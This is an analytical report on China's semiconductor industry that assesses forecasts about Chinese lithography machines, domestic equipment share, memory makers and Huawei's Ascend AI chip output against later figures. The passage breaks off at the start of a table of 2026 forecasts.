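Counting chips instead of measuring their value makes China's progress look faster, because a cheap chip for a household appliance counts as much as an AI processor. Wang (2026) reports in *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* that Chinese output rose from 108.72 billion chips in 2015 to 484.28 billion in 2025.

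### Memory and the forecast for 2026

In May 2022, IC Insights forecast that integrated circuit production in China would equal 21.2% of the country's integrated circuit market in 2026, according to EMSNow's *China-Based IC Production to Represent 21.2% of China IC Market in 2026*. The forecast is unresolved, and memory prices may determine whether it proves correct.

Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, reported for the state-run Global Times that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.8 billion, seven times as much as a year earlier. Its revenue for the second and third quarters combined was about $33 billion, almost as much as all the chip factories in China produced in 2025. CXMT's chief executive credited new capacity and better yields, but also higher DRAM prices during a shortage that began in 2025. Higher prices also make China's memory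 imports more expensive, so the effect on the country's overall share is uncertain. If IC Insights' forecast for 2026 proves too low, the reason may be the worldwide shortage, which the firm could not have foreseen four years earlier.

CXMT's products are also improving. STEEL Team and colleagues found its memory in some of Huawei's most expensive phones, next to the same Kirin 9030, while other phones of the same model had Samsung memory. Samsung made its memory for Huawei's phones with a process that has been in mass production since 2022, and they judge CXMT's process to be about one generation behind it.

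### Chinese equipment in Chinese factories

Several publications report that Chinese toolmakers had 35% of their home market in 2025, but they may all rely on one source. Van Gerven (2026), in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, attributes the figure to the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, describes it as a share of the equipment installed in Chinese factories, which could differ from the share of sales if factories keep machines in storage.

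The 35% is also an average, and the share is much lower for some types of equipment. Industry experts told CSIS in 2023 that all of China's toolmakers together could produce less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment that a 7 nm factory needs. The overall share could therefore rise a great deal before China could build such a factory on its own. Chinascope's *China Targets Raising Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency to 80 Percent* reports that executives at Naura, YMTC and SMIC have proposed that China build one on its own by 2030. They also want to raise self-sufficiency in chips to 80%, which is higher than the target China has just missed.

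### Whether the controls caused the gains

CSIS's localization paper attributes the shift to Chinese suppliers to "the stimulus of the controls". If that is right, progress should have sped up after the Huawei listing of 2019, the broad controls of 2022, or both. The available figures are mixed on whether it did.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New money for the Big Fund | $21 billion in 2014 | $35 billion in 2019 |
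| China's spending on chipmaking equipment | $28.3 billion in 2022 | $49.3 billion in 2025 |
| Research spending at eight leading Chinese toolmakers | Very fast growth up to 2021 | Somewhat slower growth |
| Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market | 10–15% before the 2022 controls | 35% in 2025 |
| Share of China's chips made in China, by value | Up 0.6 points a year, 2010 to 2020 | Up 0.5 points a year, 2020 to 2025 |

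The toolmakers' market share fits the claim, since it stayed low until 2021 despite seven years of heavy subsidies and then more than doubled. But the government also changed its rules. Van Gerven cites reports that a chipmaker now must buy at least half of its new equipment from Chinese suppliers to get an expansion approved. Outsiders cannot tell whether Beijing introduced this requirement because of the controls, in which case the controls indirectly caused part of the gain, or would have introduced it anyway to meet its targets.

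The share of chips made in China rose no faster after 2020 than before, which is evidence against the acceleration view but does not refute it. The figure includes foreign-owned factories, and American rules made it harder for these to expand, so Chinese companies could have grown faster even though the total did not. TechInsights may also have changed how it counts since 2021.

Subsidies are also hard to interpret as a response to the restrictions. The Big Fund's second round followed the ZTE ban, but it also came five years after the first round, and the government might have renewed the fund anyway. In 2023, CSIS put public support for the industry at more than $100 billion, and its localization paper puts the total since 2014 at about $150 billion. Neither estimate gives annual amounts, so they don't show whether spending sped up after 2022.

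Demand for chips also rose for other reasons. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8% of it from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*). One of its chief executives said that orders for AI-related chips had grown faster than expected. SMIC would probably have gained some of this business without the controls, although some Chinese customers might have gone to TSMC.

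It is also unclear which year to measure the effect of the controls from. YMTC started replacing American equipment in 2019, and SMIC was working on N+2 by early 2020, so a comparison of the years before and after 2022 leaves out what companies had already done for fear of further restrictions. Starting in 2018 would include that work, but it would also mix in the effects of industrial policy, which China's leaders were expanding at the same time. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes a nationwide effort after 2018 that covered many technologies.

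Allen's comparison with electric cars, which China mastered without such controls, is also inconclusive because chips are harder to make than cars. According to MERICS, Chinese companies had 90% of China's market for electric and hybrid cars in the first half of 2024 and bought most of their parts there.

A better test would compare restricted with unrestricted products inside the chip industry. The toolmakers' gains at older nodes, which the United States restricts less, seem to count against the acceleration view. But the United States chose to restrict the products that China found hardest to replace, so Chinese companies would probably have progressed more slowly on those even without controls. Fear of future controls also affects buyers of unrestricted products, so no part of the industry shows what would have happened without controls.

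## When China would build its own lithography machines

SMIC makes its 7 nm chips on lithography machines from ASML, so export controls on those machines limit how far it can expand production of the chips. Chinese-made machines would remove that limit. Forecasts of when China will have them range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, partly because some forecasters mean a single working machine and others mean large numbers in daily use.

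### From a prototype to mass production

Immersion machines are the most advanced type of DUV machine. They keep a layer of very pure water between the lens and the wafer, which focuses the light more sharply, so they can print the features of a 28 nm chip in a single exposure. With repeated exposures, they can print those of a 7 nm chip.

An EUV machine is much harder to build. Lasers turn tiny droplets of tin into plasma, a hot gas that emits EUV light. Air and most other materials absorb this light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 study by the AI Futures Project, which mainly forecasts AI progress.

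A prototype shows only that a machine can print something, or just that its light source works. A chip factory needs machines that put every layer in the right place, at high speed, over thousands of wafers. Toolmakers reach this performance by testing and adjusting their machines in customers' factories, which takes years. The table uses the AI Futures Project's dates.

| Year | DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
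| 1988 | Nikon delivers the first DUV machine for research | |
| 1991 | ASML ships its first commercial DUV machine | |
| 1997 | | An industry consortium begins commercial development |
| 2004 | ASML ships the first immersion machine | |
| 2006–2008 | | ASML ships demonstration machines |
| 2009 | ASML ships the NXT:1950i, the first of its main immersion line | |
| 2010 | | ASML completes its first full prototype |
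| 2015 | ASML brings out the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips | |
| 2017 | | ASML ships its first machine for mass production |
| 2018 | TSMC mass-produces 7 nm chips | |
| 2020 | | TSMC mass-produces 5 nm chips |

Even delivery to a customer is weak evidence that a lithography machine is close to commercial use. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines more than a decade before any factory used EUV commercially.

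### SMEE's missed goals

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) started in 2002 to make DUV machines in China. A state research programme told it to build a "dry" machine, one without the layer of water, that used 193 nm light. SMEE fell well short, and the government launched another programme in 2008. In 2011 the company had a prototype machine for making 90 nm chips, but it has sold almost no machines of this kind. It earned about $50 million from an older type of DUV machine before dropping it for lack of interest. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* puts SMEE's world market share at only 4% in its strongest product, a still older technology called i-line.

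Chinese chipmakers did not trust lithography machines made in China. An industry executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics rather than industrial engineers had approved the machines, and that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine".

SMEE has also been working on an immersion machine for 28 nm chips. For years, the machine was known mainly through rumours. In December 2023 one of SMEE's shareholders announced online that it was ready, but the post soon disappeared. Two years later the science ministry bought an SMEE machine with "800" in its model number, a number also used for the 28 nm project. Observers took it for the 28 nm machine, but TrendForce's later reporting suggested it was an older type.

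According to CSIS, claims of breakthroughs are common because local governments, universities and companies compete for Beijing's money and attention. The city of Hangzhou, for example, recently presented a machine called Xizhi as a milestone. Xizhi draws circuits precisely with an electron beam, but it is far too slow for mass production because the beam has to cover the wafer point by point.

By 2022, forecasters had learned to discount promises from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). In *will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new lithography machine* (2022), a question now in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive, the crowd gave a 3% chance that SMEE would add a new machine to its website before the end of the year. It did not, and the forecast received a Brier score of 0.002. Assuming that nothing would change was a good way to forecast Chinese lithography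 until 2025.

### The first Chinese immersion machines

In July 2025 a CSET report found that China had made little progress in lithography over the previous five years (Fang, 2025, *China Faces 'Critical Chokepoint' in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says*). Two months later the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a 28 nm immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a secretive Shanghai company. Yuliangsheng is an affiliate of SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei, although Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier. The newspaper's sources said mass production could begin as early as 2027.

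Small-scale production began sooner. In July 2026, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered five machines and that testing had begun in chip factories.

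ASML's shares fell by about 8% on the first news of production, which suggests investors had not expected it so soon. But Reuters' source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that making "a handful" of machines is different from making machines fit for mass production. ASML expected to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), and planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027. If both companies meet their plans, ASML will make about eight machines in 2027 for each one Aishengna makes.

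The Chinese machines also depend on foreign parts. ChinaTechNews reports that some critical parts come from Japan. In September the Financial Times reported that the machine Yuliangsheng helped develop uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML (Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). If Zeiss does not supply the lenses directly, the number of machines the manufacturer can build may depend on how many lenses it can obtain indirectly.

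SMEE said in November 2026 that more than 90% of the key components in its machines for chip factories were Chinese and that the machines were moving into volume production (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). The company's history is a reason to treat these claims with caution. The percentage of Chinese components is also a poor measure of independence from foreign suppliers, because a machine can't print anything without its lens, even if it has every other part.

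China is further from a usable EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project, apparently with much help from Huawei, had built a prototype. Its builders used parts from old ASML machines and parts bought second-hand from ASML's suppliers. The prototype can produce some EUV light but had made no chips as of August 2026 (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

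### Forecasts and their scores

The table's November 2024 odds come from two RAND Forecasting Initiative questions, *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) and *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024). The August 2025 odds come from *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The AI Futures Project describes the rest.

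| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Seven chip experts surveyed by CSET | When China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry | Uncheckable |
| 2024 | ASML's chief executive | China is 10 to 15 years behind | Uncheckable |
| November 2024 | RAND's crowd | 37% chance of Chinese immersion DUV machines that process 140 wafers an hour before 2026 | Did not happen; Brier score 0.27 |
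| November 2024 | RAND's crowd | 45% chance of Chinese EUV machines that process 90 wafers an hour before 2030 | Unresolved |
| August 2025 | Metaculus crowd | 50% chance of a Chinese EUV machine by November 2027, 75% by October 2030 | Unresolved |
| March 2026 | Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030 | Unresolved |
| June 2026 | AI Futures Project | 7 nm-capable DUV machines in large-scale use between 2032 and 2038, and 5 nm-capable EUV machines between 2037 and 2044 | Unresolved |

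Much of the disagreement comes from how the questions were worded. Metaculus asks about a "fully functional" EUV machine, and the AI Futures Project thinks a single prototype might qualify many years before mass production. RAND's question excluded prototypes and required about half the speed of ASML's newest model, so its forecasters unsurprisingly gave lower odds.

Patel's forecast is also easier to meet than it sounds. The AI Futures Project points out that ASML's EUV machines were "pre-commercial" from 2006 to 2019, and the 2025 prototype may already count as pre-commercial by the same standard. Patel's DUV forecast is stricter because it rules out German lenses and Japanese parts. But it does not require the machines to make 7 nm chips in large numbers, so Patel and the AI Futures Project could both be right.

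ASML's chief executive estimated how far China was behind rather than predicting a date. The AI Futures Project compares Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to ASML's machines of about 2007, a gap of 18 years. If that comparison is fair, he slightly underestimated the gap. ASML often has reason to warn that Chinese rivals are catching up.

### RAND's experts and RAND's crowd

RAND asked its two questions to compare a crowd's forecasts with those of experts. Ying Yi Dang, the RAND fellow who helped write the questions, wanted to know what China could do in the short term under American export controls. The RAND Forecasting Initiative took forecasts from 22 October to 30 November 2024 and announced in advance that it would not score them, which gave participants less reason than usual to be careful.

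The DUV question required a machine made by a Chinese organisation that could process at least 140 wafers an hour, about half the speed of ASML's best DUV model. Machines for research or demonstration did not count. At the end of 2025 SMIC was still testing Yuliangsheng's machine, so the answer was no. The crowd's 37% forecast gives a Brier score of 0.27 (2 × 0.37²), compared with 0.50 for even odds.

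The crowd had been more accurate in early November, when the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* recorded its forecast at 25%, which would have scored 0.13. Even 25% looks high for an event that had to happen within 14 months, when no Chinese company had yet sold an immersion machine. The 45% forecast for EUV is harder to defend, because China would have to go from no publicly known prototype to fast, production-ready machines in about five years. ASML took about a decade to go from its first demonstration machines to one for mass production.

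RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (May 2026) compared forecasts from experts and a crowd. The experts used the Delphi method, in which panellists give estimates, learn what the others think and why, and then revise their estimates. According to ThinkTankWeekly's 2026 summary of the report, which has the same title, the two groups named similar factors, but the experts were slightly more accurate and put more emphasis on how little time China had.

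Only the DUV question had a known answer by then, so the experts' advantage in accuracy must come from that question. Presumably they gave China a lower chance than the crowd's 37%. One question is not enough to show that expert panels forecast better than crowds, since a panel that was always sceptical about China would also have beaten the crowd on it. The EUV question will be a better test, because the sceptical answer is less obvious over five years. RAND recommended that future studies keep collecting data and train their forecasters.

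### Forecasting from ASML's history

The AI Futures Project assumes that China will take as long to develop these machines as ASML and the rest of the industry did. It defines success as large-scale commercial use of DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips and EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips.

It calculates the date in two ways. The industry method counts from the start of development. The global industry, for example, took 30 years to get from the first DUV research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm chips in 2018. SMEE started in 2002, so at the same pace China would reach 7 nm in 2032.

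The product method starts from the best machine China has now. If Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype resembles ASML's 2007 machines, and China then takes as long as ASML and TSMC did, it would have a machine like the 2015 NXT:1980Di after 8 years, in 2033, and match TSMC's 2018 mass production after 11 years, in 2036.

| Machine | Method | Foreign precedent | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
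| DUV | Industry, early | 1988 to 2018: 30 years | SMEE starts, 2002 | 2032 |
| DUV | Industry, late | 1991 to 2018: 27 years | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV | Product, early | 2007 to 2015: 8 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| DUV | Product, late | 2007 to 2018: 11 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV | Industry, early | 1997 to 2020: 23 years | Made in China 2025 plan, 2015 | 2038 |
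| EUV | Industry, late | 1997 to 2020: 23 years | Serious development begins, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV | Product, early | 2008 to 2020: 12 years | EUV prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV | Product, late | 2006 to 2020: 14 years | EUV prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The AI Futures Project uses the midpoint of each range as its central estimate, which is about 2035 for DUV with either method. It presents these dates as a starting point for forecasters to adjust, and says that predicting either machine in the 2020s requires strong reasons.

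### How far one company's history can be trusted

The method relies almost entirely on the history of ASML, which succeeded. Canon and Nikon, the other leading lithography companies, never brought an EUV machine to market. The ranges therefore estimate how long China would take if it succeeded, and leave out the chance that its EUV project fails altogether. They are also not probability ranges, so if China built an EUV machine in 2036, a scorer could not work out how surprised the forecasters should be.

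An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* considers China's EUV effort less advanced than the AI Futures Project does. Starting the product method from ASML's position in 2004 instead of 2006 moves the late EUV forecast from 2039 to 2041.

The method can be tested on China's first immersion machine. The world's first came out in 2004, 16 years after the first DUV research machine and 13 years after ASML's first commercial one. Adding 16 years to SMEE's corresponding date of 2002 and 13 years to its date of 2011 gives a predicted range of 2018 to 2024. Yuliangsheng's machine went into testing at SMIC in 2025, one to seven years later than the method would have predicted.

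This test may underrate China's present effort. For most of those years Chinese chipmakers could buy better machines from ASML and had little reason to help a domestic supplier. Yuliangsheng, which apparently started only in 2022, had a machine in SMIC's factory about three years later, although it could hire experienced engineers and use foreign parts.

The AI Futures Project forecast large-scale commercial use in 2032 at the earliest. A month later, in July 2026, Aishengna produced five machines, which still need testing. ChinaTechNews presented this as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, but it does not contradict the forecast, because the machines are not yet in large-scale commercial use. The AI Futures Project had also expected Yuliangsheng to have a machine comparable to the NXT:1950i in 2027. If Aishengna's machine is that good, China is a year ahead of this schedule, and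 the product method gives 2032 to 2035 instead of 2033 to 2036.

A harder problem for scoring is that the AI Futures Project never defines "large-scale". If SMIC has 30 Chinese machines making 7 nm chips in 2031, people could argue about whether the forecast was wrong.

### Why China might be faster or slower

China can build on ASML's research instead of repeating it. ASML tried to make EUV light from xenon before switching to tin, so a Chinese team can start with tin. Former ASML employees can also supply unpublished knowledge. Sources in the EUV project told Reuters that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without them. The seven experts in CSET's 2021 survey considered skilled people China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, access to blueprints and the chance to examine existing machines combined. Hackers from China have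 also broken into ASML several times.

This knowledge probably saves more time in early research than in the years of testing that follow. AI may help with both by writing the machines' software, improving simulations and learning more from each experiment, though engineers would still have to run many of the experiments on real machines. The AI Futures Project considers the size of AI's effect one of its largest uncertainties.

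The Chinese government can also pay for work that is too risky for any company. ASML's suppliers invested in EUV only if they expected a profit, whereas China's Big Fund plans to spend $48 billion in its third round, with lithography as one of its targets. Some of the money supports other ways of making EUV light. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to use a particle accelerator and have reportedly received funding for a test site, but producing the light is only a small part of building a commercial machine.

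China's suppliers are a stronger reason to expect delays. Zeiss and Trumpf, which makes the lasers, already led their fields when ASML began work on EUV, while many of China's suppliers grew out of university research. Chinese companies make less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings that the country's chipmakers use with DUV machines, and they have barely begun research on coatings for EUV. CSIS adds that the state often spreads its funding across duplicate and unworkable projects. Aishengna has absorbed rival teams, which may reduce that problem but also leaves China with fewer alternatives if the design is poor.

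The AI Futures Project thinks the best sign of progress would be Chinese chipmakers using many domestic machines in production. ASML developed EUV so closely with TSMC that a TSMC director described them as "one team". Chinese chipmakers have less experience than TSMC, and foreign controls on other equipment limit their ability to test an EUV machine on 5 nm chips. They also lose money when they use a domestic machine instead of an ASML machine that would yield more working chips.

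Huawei may be changing this. According to Stanciuc, the company invests in lithography suppliers, helps them get their machines into factories, and is testing the DUV machine on its own production lines. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the Financial Times that Huawei acts as the project manager of China's DUV effort, which needs thousands of suppliers and customers to work together.

American policy could push chipmakers in the same direction. The MATCH Act, a bill that a congressional committee approved in April 2026, would stop ASML from selling machines to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT or servicing the ones they already have. These three companies are the first customers for Aishengna's machine. The law would give them a strong reason to make that machine work, but it would also make the ASML machines they rely on in the meantime harder to keep running.

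## How many AI chips China would make

Huawei makes more AI processors than any other Chinese company. It sells them under the name Ascend but doesn't publish how many it ships. Forecasts for 2025 ran from 200,000 to one million. The market research firm IDC later counted about 812,000.

### Forecasts of Huawei's output in 2025

The lowest forecast came from the US government. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make "at or below 200,000" Ascend chips that year. A congressman had asked whether that number, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already used, covered Huawei or all Chinese companies (Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). Kessler also warned against "a false sense of security", because China was catching up quickly (Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited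 in 2025* (2025)).

Analysts outside the government expected far more. In May, Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho Securities forecast that Huawei would ship 700,000 Ascend chips in 2025, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000, according to TrendForce. In September, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000. The research firm Bernstein expected 700,000, according to Epoch AI, which keeps a dataset of AI chip sales.

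Nvidia gave the highest estimate, that Huawei would sell one million AI chips in 2025, in a report to the US government that year, which the news magazine The Wire China reviewed. Nvidia wanted permission to sell its own chips in China and presented Huawei as a dangerous rival. It had done no new modelling and took its figures from research groups and banks.

In December 2025, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* used a median case of 400,000 Huawei AI chips and a high case of 800,000. McGuire included the high case to show that Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia even if it made many more chips than he expected.

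The table compares each forecast with IDC's count. A forecast within 15% of the count is scored as right, because the count is an estimate. With a limit of 10%, the two forecasts of 700,000 would be scored as wrong.

| Date in 2025 | Forecaster | Huawei AI chips | Error | Verdict on total shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Wall Street Journal | More than 800,000 | −1% | Right |
| May | Mizuho | 700,000 | −14% | Right |
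| June | Kessler | At most 200,000 | −75% | Wrong |
| September | SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | −1% | Right |
| December | McGuire, median case | 400,000 | −51% | Wrong |
| December | McGuire, high case | 800,000 | −1% | Not a forecast |
| Undated | Bernstein | 700,000 | −14% | Right |
| Undated | Nvidia | 1 million | +23% | Wrong |

SemiAnalysis published when eight months of the year had passed, so the Wall Street Journal's report from the spring is the more impressive success.

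McGuire described his high case as double the highest public estimates, although at least four published estimates were 700,000 or higher. He cites SemiAnalysis as expecting only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. Patel and colleagues estimated that Chinese-made memory could support a similar number, 250,000 to 300,000, in 2026, so McGuire may have attached the SemiAnalysis figure to the wrong year.

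IDC's count is unofficial, and its category of AI accelerators may include chips that some forecasters left out. Epoch AI's best estimate of 800,000 agrees with IDC's count but adds little support for it, because Epoch relied heavily on SemiAnalysis for the most advanced chip.

### Processors, dies and factory capacity

Kessler spoke of production capacity, while IDC counted shipments. These measures can differ widely because Huawei can ship processors made from parts it bought earlier, and a factory can make parts that Huawei never turns into processors.

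Each Ascend 910C has two dies, and the older 910B has one. SemiAnalysis's forecast of 805,000 processors consists of 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs:

(653,000 × 2) + (152,000 × 1) = 1,458,000 dies

Bernstein expected 350,000 of each model, which would need 1,050,000 dies. SemiAnalysis therefore forecast 15% more processors than Bernstein but 39% more dies. People also confuse dies with processors. Nvidia's report cited a stock of 2 to 3 million Huawei "chips" made by TSMC, but these were almost certainly Huawei's 2.9 million hoarded dies, not finished processors.

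That stock of TSMC dies could account for everything Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Huawei's 2024 output, about 450,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs, took roughly 550,000 dies. Adding SemiAnalysis's figure for 2025 brings the total to about 2 million dies. The TSMC dies would have covered this even if Huawei had lost 30% of them in packaging and testing. In principle, Huawei could have shipped 812,000 processors in 2025 without any dies from SMIC.

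Huawei probably used some SMIC dies, but outsiders don't know how many. Patel and colleagues counted dies from both SMIC and TSMC in their forecast. McGuire thinks TSMC may have made the vast majority, or even all, of the dies. His evidence is that Huawei's roadmap for 2026 showed weaker chips than the 910C, which would make sense if SMIC could not produce the 910C's large dies in quantity.

SMIC's capacity is just as hard to estimate, because SMIC can use the same production lines for phone processors. About 80 dies of the 910C's size fit on a wafer. At a 30% yield, roughly Mizuho's estimate, each wafer supplies 24 working dies, enough for 12 processors. Making 200,000 processors a year, Kessler's ceiling, would then take about 1,400 wafers a month. That is only about 3% of SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below, which Patel and colleagues conservatively put at 45,000 wafers a month by the end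 of 2025. The number of AI chips SMIC can make therefore depends mostly on how many wafers it is willing to divert from other products.

New capacity also takes time to increase shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from starting the wafer to finishing the package, compared with three months for a similar chip at TSMC. At that pace, a wafer that SMIC started after April 2025 would normally have become a finished processor in 2026.

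### Whether Kessler was wrong

Kessler's estimate gets a different verdict depending on what he was counting.

| What the 200,000 refers to | Evidence for 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All Ascend processors that Huawei shipped | About 812,000, according to IDC | Wrong |
| 910Cs that Huawei could have built from all the dies SMIC made | Up to 750,000, if SMIC made 1.5 million dies | Probably wrong |
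| Shipped processors that contained SMIC dies | Unknown | Uncheckable |
| Shipped processors with dies and memory from Chinese factories | Close to none | Right |

The figure of 1.5 million dies is McGuire's reading of SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's output. Patel and colleagues expected many of these dies to go unused because Huawei lacked the memory to go with them.

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, which would explain why its number was so far below everyone else's. But Kessler didn't mention foreign dies or memory, and he projected that most or all of the 200,000 would be delivered to companies in China, so he seems to have meant finished processors. Lawmakers wanted to know how many AI chips Huawei could supply that year, and his answer was too low by a factor of four.

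The estimate of entirely Chinese production is still useful for predicting what happens when the stocks run out. Other forecasters also expected roughly the same number a year later. SemiAnalysis thought Chinese memory would support 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, and Epoch AI puts the number of Ascends with Chinese HBM that year at 240,000.

### Why more chips can mean a smaller share of computing power

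The number of chips is a poor measure of how much AI a country can train or run, because some chips are many times faster than others. McGuire multiplied each company's output by the processing power of its chips. The table uses his high case for Huawei. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's AI chips | 0.8 million | 2 million | 4 million |
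| Nvidia's AI chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, by number | 18% | 30% | 40% |
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's, by computing power | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Power of the average Huawei chip compared with the average Nvidia chip | 28% | 13% | 5% |

In this scenario, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, while Nvidia slightly more than doubles its output. Huawei still falls further behind because the performance ratio of Nvidia's average chip to Huawei's grows more than fivefold. In McGuire's median case, Huawei's share falls from under 3% to 1%.

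Huawei's new chips are also weaker than its old ones. The 950PR, introduced in March 2026, has two dies of about 400 mm² each, while each die in the 910C is about 665 mm². A later Epoch AI report on Huawei's prospects until 2030 suggests that Huawei chose smaller dies to raise the yield, because it now depends more on SMIC. If 30% of the 910C's dies work, about 48% of the smaller dies would work at the same defect density (0.3^(400/665)). More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get about 69 working dies per wafer instead of 24.

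Huawei can therefore ship many more processors, each with less computing power. Epoch AI's median estimates put Huawei's output at 800,000 processors in 2025, equivalent to 530,000 Nvidia H100s, and at 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The number of processors rises by 88%, but their total computing power rises by only 66%.

Nvidia's output in 2026 is equivalent to about 23 million H100s on the same estimates, so Huawei's output is a little under 4% of Nvidia's. That supports McGuire's forecast for 2026, although he assumed two million Huawei chips. His forecast for 2027 is unresolved. Both calculations rely on published specifications and guesses about output, and the specifications probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. The 910C's specified processing power is about 80% of an H100's, but researchers at the AI developer DeepSeek found that it performed only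 60% as well as an H100.

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, and a newer system is designed for 8,192, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. Linking more chips may let one customer train a model that would otherwise need better ones, and Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei is most competitive. But it does not increase the total supply of chips, since those used in one large system are not available for another.

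### Memory as the limit

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output for 2026 by asking where it could get memory.

| Processor | Source of memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM from the 2024 stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

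Half of the processors are unaffected by the shortage because they use cheaper, slower memory. Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt, which requires a lot of calculation but moves less data than writing the answer. It keeps the scarce HBM for the 950DT. The estimates for smuggled memory are the least reliable in the table. Epoch AI derived them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls them highly speculative.

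Patel and colleagues had also identified memory as the limit, but their forecast was stronger. They predicted in September 2025 that without more foreign HBM Huawei could not make one million Ascends in 2026, and that without smuggling it would make fewer than in 2025. Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Its shipments for the full year would be lower than in 2025 only if it shipped fewer than 240,000 in the second half.

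Strictly, the forecast can't be checked, because some smuggling apparently occurred. But smuggled memory does not explain the forecast's error. It accounts for about 230,000 of the 1.5 million processors in Epoch AI's estimate, including those made with stockpiled memory that would have been used earlier without the smuggling in 2025. Without these processors, Huawei would still make nearly 1.3 million. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. They were probably right that it makes a worse chip, but Huawei still sold chips that used it.

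Whether Huawei is falling further behind depends partly on whether the stockpile is counted. McGuire's comparison starts in 2025, when stockpiled foreign dies and memory raised Huawei's output, and his percentages fall from there. Epoch AI also modelled what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In that case Huawei would be very far behind but gain ground, producing about 0.5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and about 1% in 2028.

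Two factors make up this gap. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's Chinese suppliers provide, and its chips get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which multiplies to a gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in HBM to shrink to 11 times as CXMT expands, and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, for a gap of about 100 times. Chip quality would then account for almost as much of the gap as memory. Even with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese suppliers provide in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

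### Forecasts for 2026

Most forecasts for 2026 cover the whole year, so mid-year figures can only indicate whether those forecasts are on track. Some forecasts are company plans, which count here because companies normally expect to carry out their plans.

| Forecaster | Forecast for 2026 | Verdict |
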